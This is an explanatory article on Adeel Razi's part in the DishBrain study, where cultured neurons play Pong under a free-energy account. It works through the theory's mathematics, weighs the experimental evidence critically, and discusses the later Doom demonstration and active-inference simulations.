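# Adeel Razi's free-energy account of DishBrain and of intelligence

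## Razi's part in DishBrain and the theory behind it

Adeel Razi, a computational neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne, was one of ten researchers who wrote the study that introduced DishBrain. In DishBrain, a thin layer, or culture, of living neurons on an electrode chip steers the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses encode the position of the ball, software turns the neurons' firing into movements of the paddle, and the state of the game then determines which pulses come next. In the study, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported that cultures of mouse and human cells got better at the game within minutes. Their explanation draws on the free-energy principle, a theory developed by their co-author, the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

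The Melbourne start-up Cortical Labs built the system with academic partners. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, led the work, and his co-authors came from Cortical Labs, Monash, the University of Melbourne, the Hudson Institute of Medical Research and University College London. Kagan and co-author Andy Kitchen own shares in Cortical Labs and have an interest in related patents. The paper's declaration of interests does not list Razi, whose funding came from Australian public research bodies.

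The DishBrain paper's contribution statement credits Razi with conceptualisation, alongside Kagan, Kitchen and Friston, and with reviewing and editing the text. Kagan and Kitchen developed the methods and wrote the software. Other combinations of authors grew the cells, ran the sessions and analysed the recordings, and Kagan alone is credited with supervision. It would therefore be wrong to call DishBrain Razi's experiment. In an interview with Do (2023) for CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Razi described a somewhat wider role, providing academic leadership, computational expertise and the theoretical framework for the project. The two accounts need not conflict, since the credits concern one article and the interview concerns a collaboration that began in 2019 and was still going on.

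Razi had worked on that framework before DishBrain, though he did not invent it. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) simulated cell-like units that followed Friston's principle and assembled themselves into a larger unit with its own boundary. The DishBrain paper cites this work where it introduces the theory. The published credits don't show how much of the theoretical thinking in DishBrain came from Razi and how much from Friston.

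### Surprise and free energy

According to Ramstead's *The Free Energy Principle* (2024), Friston proposed the principle in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. Friston and others have since extended it to immune systems, evolution, robots and, in its most general form, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings.

The theory starts from the fact that each living thing keeps to a small part of the range of conditions it could be in. A human body stays near 37 °C for decades and is in grave danger at 25 °C. The theory expresses this in terms of probability. Given a model of what a creature usually senses, every observation x has some probability p(x), and its surprise is −ln p(x). An observation that was certain to occur has a surprise of zero, one with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise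 of 4.605 nats. Surprise here is a mathematical quantity, not a feeling, and it always depends on the model. A body temperature of 25 °C, for example, is unremarkable for a lizard. The average surprise of a signal is its information entropy, so a creature whose surprise stays low over time has fairly predictable input. Kagan and colleagues sometimes use the word more loosely, to mean the gap between a model's predictions and the sensory input.

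The theory uses a generative model, which assigns a joint probability p(w, x) to hidden causes w and the observations x they produce. Suppose, for example, that a ball is on either the left or the right, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each side. A signal then arrives that has probability 0.9 when the ball is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right. The joint probability of "left" and the signal is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and that of "right" and the signal is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These sum to p(x) = 0.5, so the surprise of the signal is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. Bayes' rule gives the correct beliefs about the ball, which are 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for left and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for right.

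With two possible causes this is easy. But p(x) is a sum over every cause that could have produced the signal, and Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, point out that in many realistic problems nobody can compute that sum. Neither the surprise nor the correct beliefs are then available directly. Variational free energy, F, is a way round the difficulty. Its ingredients are the generative model, the observation and whatever beliefs q(w) the system has at the moment, where a "belief" is only a probability distribution that the system's internal state encodes:

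F = Σ q(w) ln [ q(w) / p(w, x) ]

The sum runs over the hidden causes. Because p(w, x) equals p(w | x) times p(x), the logarithm splits into two parts:

F = D[ q(w) ‖ p(w | x) ] − ln p(x)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the system's beliefs are from those that would be correct given its model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The other term, −ln p(x), is the surprise, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. A system that adjusts q to reduce F moves towards the correct beliefs without calculating them.

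Suppose the signal in the example has arrived but the system still gives each side a probability of 0.5. Then F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) = 1.204 nats. Of this, 0.693 is surprise and the remaining 0.511 is the divergence between the system's beliefs and the correct ones. If the beliefs move to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence falls to zero and F falls to 0.693.

Going past 0.9 does not help, and jumping to certainty gives a higher free energy than stopping there. Mann and colleagues divide free energy differently, into a penalty for moving away from the prior and a penalty for failing to explain the observation, which makes the reason easy to see. The rounded figures for the ball are as follows.

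| Beliefs (left / right) | Penalty for leaving the prior | Penalty for explaining the signal badly | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.799 |

Their own example is a cat that meows out of sight in either the kitchen or the bedroom, and there too F is lowest at exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

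Despite the shared name, variational free energy differs from thermodynamic free energy, which concerns heat and work. A cell culture that lowers its variational free energy does not necessarily use less energy. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, locate the difference in the entropy term. In variational free energy (F), this term is the entropy of beliefs about the outside world. Lowering F usually raises that entropy while reducing the entropy of the system's own internal states.

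### Acting, and the boundary that makes it possible

Revising beliefs can lower free energy only as far as the surprise of the signal itself. Once the system's beliefs about where the ball is reach 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is zero and the remaining 0.693 nats are all surprise. A different signal could reduce that. If the system could act to bring about an input with probability 0.95 under its model, the surprise would be 0.051 nats.

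A system can therefore change its beliefs until they fit its input, or act on the world until the input fits its beliefs. Learning, which alters the model itself over a longer period, belongs to the first route. Active inference is the application of the free-energy principle to systems that can do both. Kagan (2022), in *What Can Brain Cells on a Microchip Tell Us About Intelligence?*, illustrates it with someone reaching for a glass of water. The movement tests the brain's model of where the glass stands, and if the model is wrong, the person may knock the glass over. Choosing an action also means dealing with signals that have not yet arrived, for which the theory uses a further score, expected free energy.

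All this presupposes a boundary between the system and the world, which the theory defines with a Markov blanket, a concept from statistics. Palacios and colleagues sort states into four groups. External states lie outside the system and internal states inside it. Between them are sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. The sensory and active states make up the blanket. Internal and external states are conditionally independent given the blanket, which means that anyone who knew the blanket's state would learn nothing more about the inside from looking at the outside, or the reverse. In a cell, the receptors on the membrane are sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it are active states. A brain's blanket might consist of all its sense receptors and all the junctions where its nerves meet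 muscle, so a blanket need not be a physical skin.

DishBrain fits the scheme fairly naturally. The program that runs the game is the outside. The stimulation the culture receives through the electrodes is the sensory part, the firing that the software reads to move the paddle is the active part, and the rest of the culture's activity is internal. The fit depends on the closed loop, in which the culture's activity changes the stimulation it receives next. Without that loop, the firing would not affect the game, and a culture could lower its free energy only by adapting to whatever stimulation it received.

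Closed loops had been used before DishBrain. Kagan and colleagues cite work from 2008 in which closed-loop feedback caused considerable plasticity, or change in how a network of neurons responds. But the earlier experiments that applied the free-energy principle to cultures did not use a loop. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, stimulated cultured cortical cells with pulse trains of known statistical structure and tested whether the responses matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Kagan and colleagues took this and related experiments as evidence that neurons in a dish can separate the hidden sources of a mixed signal, which supports the perceptual half of the theory. They wanted to test the other half, in which neurons also change the input they receive.

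### From the principle to a prediction about neurons

A trainer can get an animal to play a game by giving it food, but the DishBrain team had no access to dopamine or any other reward system that could supply incentives to a culture in real time, as one member explains in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. Kagan adds that cultures are unlikely to contain the reward pathways of a whole animal, and that even if they did, nobody would have a reproducible way of controlling them. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023), a later paper co-written by Razi and Kagan, uses this to argue for the theory, on the grounds that no one knows what a given culture finds rewarding but free-energy theorists do know that it finds surprise and unpredictability aversive. If experimenters don't know what a culture finds rewarding, however,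 some of the stimulation may act on the cells as a reward without anyone having intended it.

In their 2022 paper, Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons change their activity in ways that lower free energy, then unpredictable input after a miss should be enough to shape what they do. In the Pong environment, a miss would bring random pulses, and a hit would bring the same brief pulse pattern every time. Without appealing to reward, they predicted that a culture would alter its internal activity to avoid the states that lead to unpredictable stimulation, and that this would show up as control of the paddle.

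The arithmetic of the ball shows why the pulses after a miss had to be random and not just unpleasant. A culture could adapt to a strong stimulus that always took the same form, because a model that had learned to expect it would give it a high probability and therefore a low surprise. The chip had eight stimulating electrodes. If the next pulse is equally likely to come from any of them, the best possible model gives each a probability of 1/8, and the surprise stays at ln 8, or 2.079 nats, however long the exposure lasts. The culture then can't reduce its surprise by predicting the pulses better, only by no longer missing the ball. This figure assumes that the culture's model, if it has one, tells the eight electrodes apart, so pulses that are random to the engineer are not necessarily surprising to the cells.

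This prediction about cultures is much more specific than the free-energy principle and does not follow from it alone. Kagan and colleagues write that any self-organising system separate from its environment "seeks to minimize" its free energy. Ramstead writes more cautiously that such a system will look to an outside observer as if it were doing so. In their exposition of the mathematics, Friston and colleagues compare the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate the path of a particular throw of a ball but not to learn how to throw one. In their view, a falsifiable theory starts with the choice of a particular generative model for a particular system.

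The Pong prediction rests on several assumptions about the cells that do not follow from the free-energy principle. Their activity has to embody a model on which random pulses are improbable. Their connections have to change fast enough to affect play within a session. Those changes also have to affect how the cells move the paddle, when the cells could instead just become less responsive to stimulation of any kind. A failed experiment could have meant that one of these assumptions was wrong, without counting against the principle.

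Someone could also have made the prediction without the free-energy principle. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular pulses after a hit may stabilise the synaptic connections that were active at the time, while the random pulses after a miss disrupt them. They offer this as a possible mechanism underlying the free-energy account, not a rival to it, but a physiologist with no interest in Friston's theory could have started from the synapses and designed much the same feedback. Telling the two explanations apart would require a detailed generative model of the culture, with quantitative predictions that the recordings could contradict. Isomura and Friston had attempted a similar model for cultures that only received signals. In their 2022 paper, Kagan and colleagues list as future work a model for cultures that also act.

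## The Pong experiment and what it measured

Kagan and colleagues grew their cultures on a commercial chip with about 26,000 electrodes in 8 mm². Each mouse culture started with about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos. For the human cultures, the team turned stem cells into cortical neurons and put about a million cells on each chip. In a later part of the study, they used a quicker method that started with 100,000 neurons and some supporting cells.

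Eight electrodes in one part of the chip delivered the stimulation. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle. The 75 mV pulses came faster as the ball approached, rising from 4 per second at the far wall to 40 per second at the paddle's wall. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the spikes (the electrical pulses of firing neurons) in two motor regions elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Cultures rarely fire evenly, so the software also scaled each region's activity towards a common target of 20 Hz. No part of the software could learn the game.

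The events after a hit and after a miss differed in several ways.

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | All eight electrodes together, at regular intervals | Random electrodes at random times |
| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
| Frequency | 100 Hz | 5 Hz |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a 4-second pause |
| Ball | Carries on | Restarts in a random direction |

The free-energy hypothesis concerns only how predictable the feedback is. But a miss also interrupted the game and brought pulses at twice the voltage used after a hit, for forty times as long. Kagan and colleagues chose the higher voltage, 150 mV, because in theory it should make cells fire whatever state they are in, which they expected to be more disruptive. Play could therefore have improved because of the strength or length of the stimulation rather than its randomness, and the basic experiment can't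 distinguish these explanations.

The recording electrodes could also pick up the stimulation itself, which the software would then count as firing. The team's first method of screening out these false spikes proved unreliable in pilot tests, so they replaced it with one that ignored all motor activity whenever the system sent a stimulation command. They also ran the game on chips without cells, where any leftover interference would still have moved the paddle.

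### How much the cultures improved

The main measure was average rally length, the mean number of hits before a miss. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with minutes 6 to 20 in 399 sessions. Their controls were dishes that held only nutrient fluid, rest sessions in which cultures moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and simulations in which random noise moved the paddle.

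| Group | Sessions | Source | Rally length, minutes 0–5 | Rally length, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 138 | 11 cultures | 0.674 | 1.129 |
| Mouse cells | 101 | 9 cultures | 0.780 | 1.020 |
| Empty dish | 80 | 6 chips | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| Rest | 42 | 20 cultures | 0.765 | 0.815 |
| Simulation | 38 | 3 random seeds | 0.832 | 0.801 |

Only the human and mouse cultures that played the game improved significantly, and in the later period both did better than every control group. They still played poorly. A rally length of 1.129 corresponds to roughly 53 hits in 100 attempts, compared with about 47 for an empty dish.

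Human cultures also began well below the empty dishes. They gained 0.455, but the first 0.198 only brought them up to the empty dishes' later score, leaving an advantage of 0.257, compared with 0.148 for mouse cultures. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the human cells may at first have controlled the paddle badly or "explored". They also write that human cultures started significantly worse than mouse cultures, but their supplementary statistics give p = 0.08 for that comparison, above their threshold of 0.05.

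Two other measures support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Human cultures missed the first ball in 54.5% of rallies early on and 48.2% later. Their share of long rallies, with more than three hits in a row, rose from 4.4% to 10.6%, but the later figure was not significantly higher than the 9.3% for empty dishes in the same period. The pattern was reversed for mouse cultures. They had significantly more long rallies (12.2%) than empty dishes, but their rate of missing the first ball was not significantly lower.

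Moving the paddle more does not explain the improvement. The simulated paddle travelled about one and a half times as far as the human cultures' paddle, but its performance did not improve. Kagan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between paddle movement and rally length.

The statistics make the result look more certain than it is, because the tests treat each session as an independent observation. The 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures, an average of about 12.5 each, and sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another. If improvements within a culture had a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction would reduce the 138 sessions to the equivalent of about 31 independent ones. An effect of this size could survive such a correction, but the published p-value for the human improvement, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, is unreliable. The investigators did not randomise the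 experiments and knew which condition they were running, though they concealed the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

The improvement also did not reliably last from one day to the next. Cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session, which Kagan and colleagues find unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. This repeated improvement is some evidence that the effect is real, but it would also be expected if stimulation temporarily changed how easily the cells fired, without storing anything about the game.

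### Changing the feedback

A second study, with 486 sessions over three days, varied what happened after a hit or a miss. The Stimulus condition kept the original feedback. In the Silent condition, stimulation stopped for a period after a miss before the ball restarted in a random direction, and a hit no longer brought the regular pulses. In the No-feedback condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. The culture still received the ball's position, but no separate feedback for hits or misses.

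The team compared each session with the same culture's performance at rest, to allow for differences between cultures. Later in the sessions, average rally length was 43.4% above rest in the Stimulus condition, 21.4% in Silent and 8.2% in No-feedback. Only Stimulus improved significantly over time. Yet Silent also outperformed No-feedback (p = 0.027), which is harder to explain because the Silent condition had no random pulses.

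Kagan and colleagues explain the results by the way the ball restarts after a miss. After a hit, the ball follows a path that the culture could in principle predict, but after a miss its new direction is random, even if nothing else happens. A miss therefore creates some uncertainty in the Silent condition and much more in the Stimulus condition. On this reading, the three results correspond to how unpredictable a miss is in each condition.

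The study's control data make the Silent result less impressive. During the game, rally length was 18.7% above rest for chips with non-neural kidney cells and 14.4% above rest for chips with only nutrient fluid, though neither can learn Pong. The paper doesn't directly test Silent against these chips, but Silent's 21.4% is not far above their figures, and Silent showed no significant improvement within sessions. The No-feedback condition also changed the game itself by removing the restart, which may have affected how often a paddle hits the ball by chance. Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions about the closed loop tentative, partly because the stimulation statistics differed between the control experiments.

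### Avoiding stimulation without predicting it

Cultures had learned from simpler feedback two decades earlier. In experiments published in 2001, Shahaf and Marom stimulated rat cortical cultures until a chosen group of neurons responded within a set time, then switched the stimulation off. After repeated cycles, the neurons responded reliably and quickly. Marom proposed that stimulation keeps changing a network's connections, and that removing it leaves the latest ones in place.

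In *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (2016), Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami proposed a different mechanism, based on spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, the connection from one neuron to another strengthens if the first fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the second, and weakens if it fires shortly after. Suppose stimulation makes an input neuron fire, which makes an output neuron fire, which switches the stimulation off. Because the input neuron fired just before the output neuron, the connection strengthens, and the response that ends the stimulation becomes more likely. If the output neuron's firing instead switches stimulation on, the input neuron fires just after the output neuron, and the connection weakens.

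In Sinapayen and colleagues' simulations of 100 neurons, 18 of 20 networks learned a selective version of Shahaf and Marom's task, and none did without external stimulation. They also connected networks to a simulated robot whose sensors stimulated the network near walls. By the end, robots that could stop the stimulation by turning away spent 43% of their time near walls, compared with 64% for robots that received constant stimulation. They note that their network, unlike one that follows the free-energy principle, does not predict its input.

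This mechanism could account for learning in DishBrain's Stimulus condition, where firing that ends in a miss is followed by four seconds of strong pulses. The regular pulses after a hit are stimulation too, but they are weaker and last only a tenth of a second. Timing may be a problem, though, because the firing that puts the paddle in the wrong place may come much more than 20 milliseconds before the miss.

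The Silent condition, in which a miss was followed by four seconds without stimulation, is more revealing. If cultures change in ways that reduce stimulation of any kind, the silence should reward missing, and play should get worse. Kagan and colleagues found no such decline, which counts against the simplest avoidance explanation. But the result is only weak evidence for the free-energy account, because the Silent cultures performed close to the level of chips that contained no neurons.

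Kagan and colleagues offer a synaptic explanation, in which regular pulses stabilise connections and random ones disrupt them. This also fits the success of the Stimulus condition, but it does not obviously explain why Silent beat No-feedback, since Silent had neither kind of pulse. Perhaps the pause let tired synapses recover, but the study did not test this.

The experimenters could have separated the explanations better by delivering the same pattern of pulses after every miss, at 150 mV for four seconds. If unpredictability drives the learning, cultures should get used to the pattern and improve less than with random pulses. If the strength or duration of the pulses drives it, the fixed pattern should work about as well. The experimenters would also have to keep the regular pulses after hits. The Silent condition removed both these and the random pulses, so the drop from 43.4% to 21.4%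 could have come from either change.

Even that experiment might not settle the matter, because avoidance and prediction can come from the same synaptic rule. *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) extended the work on stimulus avoidance by showing that simulated networks with only spike-timing-dependent plasticity learned to predict sequences of input, which reduced the effect of the stimulation on them. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) adds that unexpected stimulation usually reflects a change in the environment, so a network that avoids it keeps its internal state more stable. This result is close to what free-energy theorists expect, but the explanation starts from synapses and does not need a generative model.

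### Entropy as a stand-in for surprise

Performance alone can't show that free energy fell, so Kagan and colleagues used the information entropy of the cultures' recorded firing as a proxy for average surprise. They predicted that entropy would fall as the cultures learned the game and rise after random feedback.

They divided the chip into 18 groups of 50 neighbouring electrodes and calculated the entropy of each group's firing in windows of 100 milliseconds. The formula treats a time bin as having only two possible outcomes, a spike with probability p or no spike:

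H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Mean entropy was lower during play than at rest. During play, it rose after random feedback, while at rest, when no feedback arrived, it did not change at the corresponding times. Both results agree with the predictions. But cultures at rest received no stimulation, so the first comparison mixes the effect of playing with the effect of being stimulated.

The proxy also differs from surprise as the theory defines it, which depends on the culture's model of its input. The formula measures how much the culture's own firing varies and requires no model of the game. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a culture's internal entropy need not follow the entropy of the stimulation.

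Because entropy depends on how much a culture fires, they also divided it by the number of spikes. They compared the three kinds of feedback using this normalised value, and the result was puzzling.

| Condition | Normalised entropy before feedback (× 10⁻³) | After feedback (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 3.02 | 4.49 |
| Silent | 2.81 | 5.23 |
| No-feedback (matched times) | 3.65 | 3.46 |

Internal entropy was highest after silence, although random pulses were supposed to be more surprising and produced more learning. Kagan and colleagues respond that a rise in internal entropy may not drive learning as strongly when the external input has lower entropy. This explanation preserves the hypothesis, but it means that the proxy does not track the quantity supposed to drive learning.

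A simpler possibility is that the high normalised entropy after silence could partly reflect cells firing less, though this comes from arithmetic on the formula, not a published finding. Entropy is 0.469 bits at a spike probability of 0.1 and 0.722 bits at 0.2, so it rises with firing when spikes are fairly rare. Dividing by the spike probability reverses the order, giving 4.69 bits per spike at 0.1 and 3.61 at 0.2. If firing halved from 0.2 to 0.1 when the stimulation stopped, entropy would fall by 35% while the normalised value rose by 30%.

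The same arithmetic supports the paper's interpretation of the Stimulus condition. Both the raw and the normalised entropy rose after random feedback, and a uniform change in firing could not raise both as long as spikes remained rare. Something else must have changed, such as how evenly the spikes were spread across the chip or over time. That change could reflect surprise in the culture, or it could be the direct effect of pulses arriving at random places and times.

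Other recordings showed that activity in the sensory and motor regions was more strongly correlated during play than at rest, and that the two motor regions more often fired separately. The correlation between the motor regions also fell over the first five minutes, although time explained only 1.3% of its variation. These changes suggest that the cultures reorganised their activity, but do not show which principle governed the change. Kagan and colleagues describe their results on entropy and feedback as "interesting and supportive" but "not conclusive", and add that minimising entropy may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour. They did not measure the free energy expected to follow an action, which is the quantity that matters in active inference.

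### From Pong to Doom

Closed-loop experiments of this kind are still rare. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a review from Cortical Labs, describes the evidence for learning in such systems as limited, and it cites only the company's own 2022 paper when it refers to rigorous real-time systems. A later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared DishBrain cultures with reinforcement learning, but it used the same system, so it is not an independent replication.

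The best-known successor is a demonstration on the CL1, a commercial device from Cortical Labs that keeps human neurons alive on a chip. In February 2026 the company released a video of about 200,000 neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom, though their character died often. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan explains the training much as he did in 2022, with random signals after wrong moves and structured ones after right moves.

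The code still includes unpredictable stimulation, alongside other kinds of feedback. According to the project's documentation page *feedback system*, killing an enemy triggers a fixed pattern of pulses, while taking damage triggers faster pulses and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz, the same frequency and duration as in DishBrain. But another page, *feedback tuning*, lists wasting ammunition as a negative event that triggers 60 Hz pulses with no unpredictable stimulation. The independent researcher Sean Cole explains in *doom-neuron* that feedback can also follow the game's overall reward. Its strength then depends on how far the reward differs from the software's prediction. This difference is labelled "surprise" in the code, but it is an error in predicting reward, not surprise in the free-energy sense.

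Conventional software also handles much more of the task than it did in Pong. A reinforcement-learning program decides how to turn the game into stimulation, and a separate decoder turns spikes into actions. Because the program can learn, better play doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons have learned. Buntz (2026) reported in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that Cole had noted the decoder tended to start playing the game by itself. Cole used a simple linear decoder to limit this, and found no learning when random numbers or zeros replaced the neurons' spikes.

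That check is weaker than it sounds. In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran the code in software alone, without neurons. Three versions of the set-up were compared over 451 episodes on one machine. With the signal to the decoder intact, 27% of episodes passed a modest threshold of success, compared with 7% when noise replaced the signal and 8% when zeros did. Buntz concludes that the decoder needs a structured signal, and that only tests with a live culture could show whether neurons learn. Because the gap appeared with no cells present, a similar gap on a real CL1 would not show by itself that the cells had learned anything.

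Cole's better argument is that reward still improved in tests after the team froze the program that chooses the stimulation. But the published description includes no figures for this and no information on whether the decoder was frozen too. Scientific American also reports that the neurons and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone. A culture might produce that advantage without learning if it responded to stimulation in a useful but unchanging way. The 2022 Pong experiment is therefore still the cleaner test of the free-energy account, because its software could not learn to play.

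## What Razi and co-authors count as intelligence, and the simulations behind it

In the 2023 interview with Do, Razi called the biological neuron "the only known architecture capable of supporting general adaptive intelligence". He pointed out that a human brain runs on about as much energy as a light bulb. People also learn one task after another, whereas an artificial neural network that trains on a second task tends to forget the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Razi hoped to find a unifying principle, or a set of principles, behind how the human mind works, though he acknowledged that some people think this is impossible.

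He drew the same contrast with AI later that year, when a project he led with Cortical Labs won almost A$600,000 from an Australian national-security programme to study lifelong learning in cultures. Razi said in Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding* that the technology may eventually outperform purely silicon-based hardware. Part of the contrast is now out of date, because by 2026 a single AI model can handle a very wide range of tasks. It learns most of them together, though, which avoids the forgetting problem more than it solves it. The cultures have not yet shown lifelong learning either. They seemed to relearn Pong in each session, and *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, which Razi co-wrote in 2025, lists long-term learning and transfer between tasks as open questions.

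The idea that intelligence is the self-organised minimisation of surprise is a summary of papers Razi co-wrote, not his own formula. Neither the interview nor the grant announcement defines intelligence.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

The 2022 DishBrain paper describes intelligent behaviour as goal-directed behaviour. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), by Friston, Razi and eleven others, makes finer distinctions, sorting behaviour by what goes into choosing an action.

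A reactive system, such as a thermostat or a program that looks up the best action for each situation in a table, responds to its present input without predicting the consequences. Sentient behaviour means choosing between actions by predicting the sensory input each will bring, which insects might do. Intentional behaviour means starting from a goal state and working backwards to the present, as mammals might. These are technical definitions, and Friston and colleagues leave open whether they have anything to do with felt experience. They also accept that a baby could not act intentionally in their sense, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden causes of its input.

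They put the cultures in the sentient class but not the intentional one, which fits awkwardly with the 2022 gloss. If a culture has no goal state, its behaviour is goal-directed only in a looser sense that includes avoiding certain kinds of input. Razi and his co-authors still used the phrase "goal-directed adaptation" in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*.

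A culture could play well without being sentient in this sense. A paddle that simply stayed under the ball would play very well, but it would be reactive. To distinguish sentient from reactive behaviour in animals, psychologists change the value of an outcome after training, then check whether behaviour changes before the animal has acted and met the new outcome. The DishBrain experiments did not include such a test, so the classification rests mainly on the theory and simulations.

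### Expected free energy and a simulated game

Active inference scores each possible action by its expected free energy, G. For an action u, leaving learning aside, it is

G(u) = D[ Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c) ] + E[ H(o | s) ]

Here o is the next observation and s is the hidden state behind it. Q(o | u) is the probability distribution over observations that the system predicts if it takes action u. P(o | c) is the distribution it prefers, meaning the observations that are typical for it under its model. The first term, called risk, measures the distance between the two distributions. The second, called ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations once the state is known, so it is high for states that produce noisy observations. The full formula also subtracts how much the system expects to learn about its own model. The system is more likely to choose actions with a lower G.

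Friston and colleagues built a simulated Pong player on this basis. A ball moved diagonally, one square at a time, around a grid of 5 by 6 squares, and a paddle one square wide moved along the bottom. The player received 30 on/off inputs, one for each square, and all of them became random whenever the paddle missed the ball. Its generative model had 40 hidden states, which followed one another in a fixed loop, and a separate part with three options for the paddle (left, right or stay). At the start, the model contained almost no information about which inputs went with which state, or about the effect of the player's choices on the paddle.

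The player missed every ball for the first 150 steps, or about 40 seconds of simulated time, and then began to produce rallies of one to seven hits. According to Friston and colleagues, it had learned that certain states lead to unpredictable input, and it avoided them because their ambiguity gave them a high expected free energy.

The model had the game's timing built in. A ball that turns round at the edge squares takes 8 steps to cross a width of five squares and return, and 10 steps for a height of six, so its whole path repeats every 40 steps. The loop in the model was also exactly 40 steps long, though the player still had to learn what each moment of the game looked like. The living cultures had no such loop, because their ball restarted in a random direction after every miss. Friston and colleagues also report only one run on this grid, and they did not fit the model to recordings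 from cells. The simulation shows that a system of this design can learn short rallies, but it does not show that cultures work in the same way.

### Does such a player have to avoid noise?

Lower risk can offset higher ambiguity, so high ambiguity does not always mean high expected free energy. Suppose a player has eight possible inputs, no preference among them and nothing left to learn. One action leads to a state that always produces the same input, and another to a state in which all eight are equally likely. The second action has higher ambiguity, but its risk is zero because its even spread of inputs matches the player's even preferences.

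The table compares this case with one where the player prefers the usual input, giving it a probability of 0.65 and the other seven inputs 0.05 each. All figures are in nats.

| Preferences | Next input | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Always the usual one | 2.079 | 0 | 2.079 |
| Even | Random | 0 | 2.079 | 2.079 |
| For the usual input | Always the usual one | 0.431 | 0 | 0.431 |
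| For the usual input | Random | 0.596 | 2.079 | 2.675 |

The player avoids noise only when its preferences favour some inputs over others. This is true of any player that knows which state each action leads to and has nothing left to learn, because G then reduces to the average of −ln P(o | c), which depends on the preferences and on how often each input occurs. The 2022 prediction about cultures did not depend on preferences, because it was based on average surprise under a learned model.

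Friston and colleagues don't specify any preferences over inputs for their Pong player, although they do for players in two other simulations in the same paper. Either something else produced the avoidance, or the program contained a preference that the paper leaves out.

The learning term is an unlikely candidate. Suppose the player starts with the simulation's initial values and has visited a predictable state and a noisy state ten times each. Calculated from the formula, one more look at a single on/off input should yield about 0.009 nats of information in the predictable state and 0.047 in the noisy one. The player would still have more to learn from the noise, so this term would draw it towards a miss.

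Uncertainty about the hidden state is a more promising explanation. If an action might lead to either of two states, the player could tell which one it had reached from clear inputs, but not from random ones. This gives clear inputs an advantage of up to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even with flat preferences. But the Pong player's states followed one another in a fixed order, so this uncertainty should have become small once the player had worked out where it was in the loop. The published description is not enough to establish why the player avoided noise, but rerunning the code with each term switched off in turn would show why.

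### Adding a goal

The player did worse on an 8-by-4 grid, where the ball travelled further sideways and came back sooner. Learning took about twice as long, and no rally exceeded four hits. The player looked only a short way ahead, so by the time it foresaw a miss, the paddle could be too far away to prevent it.

Friston and colleagues then gave the player a goal by marking the states in which the paddle hits the ball as intended states. The program works backwards from these, finding every state one step before an intended state, then every state one step before those, until it reaches the present state. It then penalises any action that leads off these routes. The search takes little computation because it only uses which transitions are possible, and the player still looks just one step ahead when it chooses an action. It managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played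 fluently after three minutes.

The effect was clearest in a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between towers to match a target pattern. Of 100 problems, a player that merely preferred inputs resembling the target solved those that needed four moves or fewer. A player with the target as its goal state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more.

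Friston and colleagues suggest that the cultures were sentient but not intentional, because they never played as fluently as the player with a goal. That inference is weak. A system with a goal could still play badly because living cells are noisy, or because the software that translates their firing into paddle movements is crude.

### Can reinforcement learning explain the cultures?

In reinforcement learning, a system changes its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Friston and colleagues claim that this approach cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour, including what the cultures did. They argue that nobody knows what counts as a reward for a culture, and they point out that their simulated player learned without any reward.

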